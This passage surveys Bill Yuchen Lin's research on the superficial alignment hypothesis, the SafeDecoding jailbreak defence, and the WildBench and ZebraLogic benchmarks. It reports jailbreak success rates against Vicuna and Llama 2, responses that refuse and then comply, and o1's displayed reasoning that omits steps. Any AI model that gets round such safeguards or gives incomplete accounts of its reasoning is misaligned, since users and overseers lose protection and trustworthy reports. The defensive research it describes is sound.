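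Part of the dispute is about words, since nobody had defined "knowledge" or "superficial" precisely. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a measure. Take a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$. The complexity of the task, given the model, is the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach the target:

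$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. In these terms, the hypothesis is that many tasks need a very long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it. URIAL's prompt counts as a program of a few kilobytes.

Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, so the team looked for short ones that worked. In some cases 151 kilobytes, about the size of a small photograph, was enough for strong performance. But getting the best out of a base model could take megabytes or even gigabytes, and post-training cut this by several orders of magnitude. Both camps can claim support here. The ability was within reach after pretraining, and post-training still did a lot of work to make it easy to use. (Length also says little about importance. An instruction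 to refuse every request is a very short program.)

Researchers often ask whether a model trained with reinforcement learning can solve anything that its base model couldn't solve with many attempts. They measure this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then $\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$. A model that is right 5% of the time has a 96% chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts. Training that raised its single-attempt accuracy to 90% would be very useful, but by this test it would have added no new ability.

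Much of the evidence fits that picture:

- *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that the trained models' reasoning stayed within the limits of their base models.
- *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Longer training did add a modest gain in reasoning.
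- In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' report, accuracy on the first attempt rose by about two points, while the share of problems solved within 64 attempts fell by about three.

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites contrary evidence from an experiment by Yuan and colleagues, in which a model learned individual functions, such as $f$ and $g$, without examples of them combined as $f(g(x))$. Reinforcement learning then taught it to combine them, and the skill carried over to new settings. Combining known steps in new ways is a large part of what people mean by reasoning, so it seems wrong to call this a change of format.

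*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a reason why ordinary training so often stays within the old limits: a model learns nothing from problems it fails on every attempt. It argues that training on a planned sequence of problems can overcome this.

The claim that alignment adds little factual knowledge has held up fairly well for the kind of model Lin tested, a 2023 chatbot with 7 billion parameters. The wider claim that nearly all abilities come from pretraining looks too strong. Several of the experiments that support it used small models or short training runs, on a much smaller scale than the reinforcement learning that companies such as xAI now do.

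### SafeDecoding: a defence in the first two tokens

If the opening of an answer largely determines whether it is safe, a defence can concentrate there. Two months after the "Unlocking Spell" preprint, Lin and Radha Poovendran's group at the University of Washington published such a defence against jailbreaks, *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024). They had noticed that even when a jailbreak succeeds, the words that would begin a refusal are still among the model's likelier choices, so raising their probability can be enough to produce a refusal.

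The push comes from a second copy of the model, the "expert". To make it, the team gave the original model 36 harmful requests, used GPT-4 to pick out the answers that properly refused, and fine-tuned the copy on those. When a user sends a message, both models read it, and SafeDecoding chooses the first two tokens of the answer like this:

1. Each model ranks the possible next tokens. SafeDecoding goes down both lists until they have at least five tokens in common, and keeps only those.
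2. It gives each remaining token $x$ a new score, $P(x) = p(x) + \alpha\,(p'(x) - p(x))$, where $p$ is the original model's probability, $p'$ is the expert's, and $\alpha = 3$.
3. It rescales the scores to add up to 1 and picks a token.

From the third token on, the original model generates text as usual. In an invented example, the original model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.60 and "Sorry" 0.20, while the expert gives them 0.45 and 0.40. The new scores are 0.15 for "Sure" and 0.80 for "Sorry", so the answer opens with a refusal even though both models gave "Sure" the higher probability. On a harmless question, the two models make similar predictions, so the scores change little.

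The team tested SafeDecoding against six kinds of jailbreak. On Vicuna-7b, which had weak safety training, the jailbreaks succeeded between 40% and 100% of the time without a defence and between 0% and 9% with SafeDecoding. On the better-protected Llama-2-7b-chat, the highest success rate fell from 32% to 4%. SafeDecoding slightly lowered MT-Bench scores, from 6.70 to 6.63 for Vicuna and from 6.38 to 6.07 for Llama 2, and answers took 7% and 3% longer to generate, respectively. One rival defence, which has the model check its own output for harm, cut Llama 2's score to 1.31, apparently because it flagged so many harmless answers.

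The success rates may slightly overstate the defence's effect, because any answer containing a stock refusal phrase counts as safe. Xu and colleagues called it rare for the model to refuse and then comply, but they reported this in 31 of 250 responses, or 12%. GPT-4's separate ratings of harm also fell sharply, so most of the improvement is probably real.

Those 31 responses show the limit of fixing only the opening, since the original model generates everything from the third token on. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a different approach, in which the model assesses a request before committing to a decision. This spreads the effect of the safety training over the whole assessment, so it no longer depends on a single opening.

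## How did he propose to measure what language models can do?

Many requests to chatbots have no single right answer. Two good cover letters may not share a sentence, so a program can't mark them against an answer key. Scoring answers by their similarity to human writing, as CommonGen did, penalises unusual ones. Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers often have a strong language model do the grading, as Lin's team did with URIAL. However, *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that judge models tend to prefer longer answers and answers they wrote themselves.

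Lin tried to make this kind of judging more reliable. He also built a test that needs no judge, because each puzzle has exactly one solution.

### LLM-Blender: comparing answers side by side

Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) wanted to get better answers by combining 11 open models in *LLM-Blender*, so they needed a program that could pick out the best answer. No single model was consistently best. Vicuna came first most often, but on only 21% of 5,000 instructions.

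Earlier ranking programs mostly scored each answer by itself. Jiang and colleagues argued that this misses small differences between two decent answers, which even people can struggle to see without a direct comparison. Their system works like this:

1. All 11 models answer the same instruction.
2. PairRanker, a network with 400 million parameters, reads the instruction together with two of the answers, $i$ and $j$, and scores both. The difference, $s_{ij}$, is its confidence that $i$ is better.
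3. It repeats this for every pair, in both orders, because the order can affect the result. Eleven answers need 110 comparisons.
4. Each answer's total is $\sum_j (s_{ij} - s_{ji})$, and the totals give the ranking.
5. GenFuser, a T5 model with 3 billion parameters, reads the instruction and the top three answers and writes a new answer from them.

ChatGPT then ranked the results, with 1 as the best rank. The best single model, Open Assistant, had an average rank of 3.90. PairRanker's choices averaged 3.20 and the merged answers 3.01. Most of the gain came from PairRanker's choices, but merging mattered more in direct comparisons with Vicuna. The merged answers were at least as good as Vicuna's 71% of the time, compared with 55% for PairRanker's choices.

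The team couldn't afford a large human evaluation, so all of these results depend on ChatGPT's judgement. Each time ChatGPT compared two answers, it was also given a reference answer, and it had written about 72% of the reference answers in the dataset. GenFuser had learned to reproduce such answers, so some of its advantage may come from sounding like ChatGPT.

### WildBench: tasks from real users

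WildBench uses side-by-side comparison to test whole models. Lin and his colleagues thought existing tests were too easy or too narrow. AlpacaEval included a question about the capital of Australia and more than 20 tasks about recipes, while over 57% of Arena-Hard was coding.

They took their tasks from WildChat, AI2's collection of a million conversations between chatbots and real users. They removed toxic and non-English conversations, very short or very long requests, and near-duplicates. They kept only the last conversation from each device, so that no single user would supply many similar tasks. GPT-4-Turbo and two Claude 3 models rated the difficulty of the remaining tasks, and the team dropped any that all three rated easy. They then drew 1,500 tasks from the rest, with roughly the same mix of subjects as WildChat, and human reviewers reduced these to 1,024.

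The resulting requests are much messier than typical test questions. One user wants a poetic, fact-filled essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit, with references to ancient Indian history. Another wants the complete file structure for a realistic business game.

Each task has a checklist of five to ten questions, which GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus drafted and people reviewed. For the G20 essay, the questions include whether it is long enough and whether it has the Indian references. The checklist works much like a rubric in reinforcement learning, except that the judge gives an overall verdict instead of counting the items met. The judge reads the checklist and writes an analysis before giving the verdict, which can take other things into account.

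For WB-Reward, one of WildBench's two scores, GPT-4-Turbo compares a model's answer with those of three baseline models: GPT-4-Turbo itself, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-2-70B-chat. An answer earns 1 point if it is much better than the baseline's, 0.5 if slightly better, 0 for a tie, −0.5 if slightly worse and −1 if much worse. The score depends heavily on the baseline, and GPT-4o averaged 0.59 against Llama-2-70B-chat but only 0.015 against GPT-4-Turbo.

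To counter the preference for long answers, a slight win becomes a tie if the winning answer is more than $K$ characters longer than the losing one. The team recommended $K = 500$. Here is an invented example, in which the model being tested has written an answer of 4,200 characters:

| Baseline | Length of baseline's answer | Verdict on the tested model | Points before length rule | Points after length rule |
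|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 3,900 | Slightly worse | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3,400 | Slightly better | +0.5 | 0 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 3,000 | Much better | +1 | +1 |

The win over Haiku becomes a tie because the winning answer is 800 characters longer. The win over Llama stands because the rule doesn't apply to clear wins, even with a gap of 1,200 characters. The average for this task falls from 0.33 to 0.17. A model's WB-Reward is its average over all the tasks.

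WB-Score is simpler than WB-Reward and has no length rule. The judge uses the checklist to grade each answer from 1 to 10. The team then subtracts 5 and doubles the result, so a barely acceptable answer counts as zero. A full WB-Score run took ten minutes and cost about $5, while WB-Reward cost three to four times as much.

### How well WildBench agreed with human voters

To check the scores, Lin and colleagues compared them with Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask a question, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. The votes give each model an Elo rating, a system borrowed from chess. These are the correlations with Arena's ratings for difficult English questions in May 2024, where 1 would be perfect agreement:

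| Measure | Top 6 models | All 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| WB-Reward, with length rule | 0.984 | 0.976 |
| WB-Reward, without length rule | 0.984 | 0.973 |
| WB-Score | 0.955 | 0.940 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.909 | 0.925 |
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 0.892 | 0.951 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.865 | 0.952 |
| Average length of answers | 0.472 | 0.554 |

WB-Reward did best in both columns. The case for WB-Score is weaker because it beat AlpacaEval only among the top six models, and with so few models one unusual result can change a correlation a lot. The length rule made almost no difference. In a separate experiment, the checklists raised WB-Score's correlation slightly, from 0.905 to 0.925.

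The choice of tasks probably mattered more. AlpacaEval 2 ranked a specially tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters well above the standard version with 70 billion. On WildBench, the larger model had the higher WB-Score, 60.4 to 53.9. The smaller model kept up only on creative tasks and requests for information, and requests for information make up more than half of AlpacaEval.

Agreement with Arena is also limited evidence. Lin and colleagues complained that Arena didn't publish its data and couldn't test every model on the same questions. Its voters may also share some of the judge's weaknesses. If both favor long, confident answers, they can agree and both be wrong. The correlation of 0.554 between length and Arena rating is consistent with this, although better models may write longer answers because they include more useful information.

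Length may still affect WB-Score. In the results table of *DRIFT* (2025), a tuned model with 14 billion parameters has almost the same average task score as GPT-4o (59.27 against 59.30) but a clearly lower Elo rating on the same leaderboard. Its answers are about 15% longer. Lin and colleagues pointed out that Llama-2-70B-chat ranked 33rd and Llama-3-70B ranked 5th, although their answers were equally long. This shows that long answers aren't enough to make a weak model rank highly, but length could still give one good model an advantage over another.

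WildBench scores can also depend on which model judges the answers. GPT-4-Turbo rated the difficulty of the tasks, helped to write the checklists, served as a baseline and judged the answers. When Lin's team tried Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the models on the leaderboard were often far apart. *SARL* (2026) reports a harder case, in which three judges rescored WildBench answers from several versions of one small model. One version scored 0.43 points above the starting model with GPT-4o as judge, 0.21 below it with GPT-5.6 Sol, and 7.98 below it with Claude 5 Sonnet. WildBench is therefore more reliable for telling a strong model from a weak one than for detecting a slight improvement from a new training method.

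### ZebraLogic: puzzles with adjustable difficulty

*ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,000 logic-grid puzzles, also known as zebra puzzles. A program can check every solution, so judging the answers was not a problem. The puzzles need almost no knowledge of the world, so they isolate reasoning better than WildBench's tasks do.

One of the paper's small examples has three houses in a row. Eric, Peter and Arnold live in them, one to a house. Each has a different drink (milk, water or tea) and a different hobby (photography, cooking or gardening). There are six clues:

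- Arnold is not in the first house.
- Eric drinks milk.
- The photographer is not in the first house.
- The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
- Arnold drinks water.
- The milk drinker is not in the second house.

The milk drinker has somebody to his left, so he can't be in house 1, and the last clue rules out house 2. Eric, who drinks milk, is therefore in house 3, and the cook is in house 2. The photographer can't be in house 1, and the cook is in house 2, so Eric is the photographer. That leaves gardening for house 1. Arnold can't be in house 1, so he is the cook in house 2 and drinks water. Peter gardens in house 1 and drinks tea.

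The team's program makes a puzzle by filling in a grid at random, listing every clue that is true of it, and removing clues one at a time as long as only one solution remains. This lets the team make puzzles as large as it likes.

It measured difficulty in two ways. The first is the number of ways to fill in the grid before reading any clues. With $N$ houses and $M$ attributes this is $(N!)^M$, so the example above has $(3!)^3 = 216$ possibilities. The largest puzzles, with six houses and six attributes, have about $10^{17}$. A large puzzle can still be easy if the clues lead straight to the answer, so the team also ran Z3, a standard logic solver, 32 times on each puzzle and counted how often it reached a contradiction and had to backtrack. A puzzle with no such conflicts usually needs only step-by-step deduction.

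A model got credit only if it filled in every cell correctly. These are the percentages of puzzles solved, by number of possible grids:

| Model | All puzzles | Under $10^3$ | $10^3$ to $10^6$ | $10^6$ to $10^{10}$ | Over $10^{10}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 81.0 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.7 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2 | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
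| Llama-3.1-405B | 32.6 | 81.3 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.7 | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.8 | 39.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

(The figure for OpenAI's o1 is the best of three runs, which flatters it slightly.)

Lin and colleagues called this decline the "curse of complexity". Larger models did better only on the easier puzzles. Llama-3.1-405B has about fifty times as many parameters as Llama-3.1-8B and solved twice as many of the smallest puzzles, but both failed on nearly all the large ones.

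Repeated sampling often produced a right answer, but picking it out was hard. When GPT-4o tried each puzzle 128 times, at least one attempt was right on 69.1% of the puzzles. Taking the most common answers among 32 attempts gave only 38.0%. The team also used a reward model, a model trained to score answers for reinforcement learning, to choose an attempt, and that gave 33.9%. It was the top model on the leaderboard of *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark Lin co-wrote that checks whether reward models score the better of two answers higher. (Models score about 20 points lower on its harder successor, *RewardBench 2* by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025).) Asking GPT-4o to look for its own mistakes raised its score from 31.7% to 33.0%, and asking again lowered it to 32.1%.

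Scores improved most with longer reasoning, which models such as o1 and R1 write out before they answer. An early version of o1 used about 5,300 hidden tokens per puzzle, ten times as many as GPT-4o wrote, and solved 71.4%. It used around 400 tokens per Z3 conflict on puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, but the number of tokens levelled off above 30 conflicts. OpenAI had also trained o1 differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

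The reasoning o1 displayed to users was often incomplete on hard puzzles. It might rule out houses 1, 4 and 5 for someone and conclude that the person lived in house 3, without mentioning house 2. The answer could still be right, so a correct grid does not prove that the argument was sound.

ZebraLogic also measured logical reasoning, which Arena's votes had largely failed to capture. GPT-4o mini solved only 20.1% of the puzzles, compared with 32.6% for Llama-3.1-405B, even though Arena's voters had rated GPT-4o mini slightly higher.

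### Where the tests stand in 2026

The paper suggested that the curse of complexity reflected inherent limits in the models of the time. Later models have overcome much of it. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top score on ZebraLogic's official leaderboard was 91.7% on 13 June 2026. Only a fifth of the puzzles are in the hardest group, so the top model, o3-mini, must have solved at least 58% of those, compared with o1's 42.5%. O3-mini dates from January 2025, which suggests that the leaderboard was out of date. Alibaba has since reported 97.3% for one of its Qwen3 models.

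Skaisgiris and colleagues reached 97.9% with a different method, in which the model only translates the clues into a formal code and a conventional solver finds the solution. The score therefore measures the model's reading more than its reasoning. They also tested models without the solver, but limited each answer to 4,096 tokens. Under that limit, a Qwen3 model built for long reasoning solved 35.5% of the puzzles, half as many as a version that answers more directly. The more likely explanation seems to be that it ran out of tokens, since o1's early version needed more than 5,000 on average. Skaisgiris and colleagues suggested that long reasoning had confused it.

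With so little left to gain on the original puzzles, they used Lin's published method to make 400 bigger ones, with up to eight houses and ten attributes. Small open models solved almost none of these unaided, even with about 30,000 tokens, while the best combination of model and solver solved 84.75%. *MultiZebraLogic* (2025), by other researchers, makes the puzzles harder without making them larger by adding irrelevant clues, and o3-mini solved only 42% of its puzzles with four houses and five attributes. The original set is still useful for research on training, and *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) uses it as one of three tests of logical reasoning.

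WildBench is harder to renew, because new tasks need new conversations, new checklists and more human review. Lin's team released two versions in the spring of 2024 and planned regular updates, but papers from 2026 still describe it as having 1,024 tasks. The team used models from 2024 to determine which of those tasks were difficult. Part of the test is public, so newer models may have trained on it.

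Researchers still use WildBench to test new training methods. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) uses one baseline, GPT-4, instead of the original three, so its scores are hard to compare with Lin's. WildBench is used less now to rank leading models. The tracking page *Wild Bench* lists only eight models, with Mistral Large 3 first at 68.5%. Stanford's evaluation software, which includes WildBench, went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

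People now also use models as agents. *K-Bench* (2026), a test built from scientists' requests to AI agents, points out that WildBench grades a single response from a general assistant, whereas an agent may carry out a whole piece of work. It describes a newer benchmark that recreates 281 tasks from real sessions between developers and agents and checks the results with programs. The best of 14 models solved 65.8%. This approach combines real users' requests, as in WildBench, with automatic checking, as in ZebraLogic, but it leaves out tasks that a program can't check.
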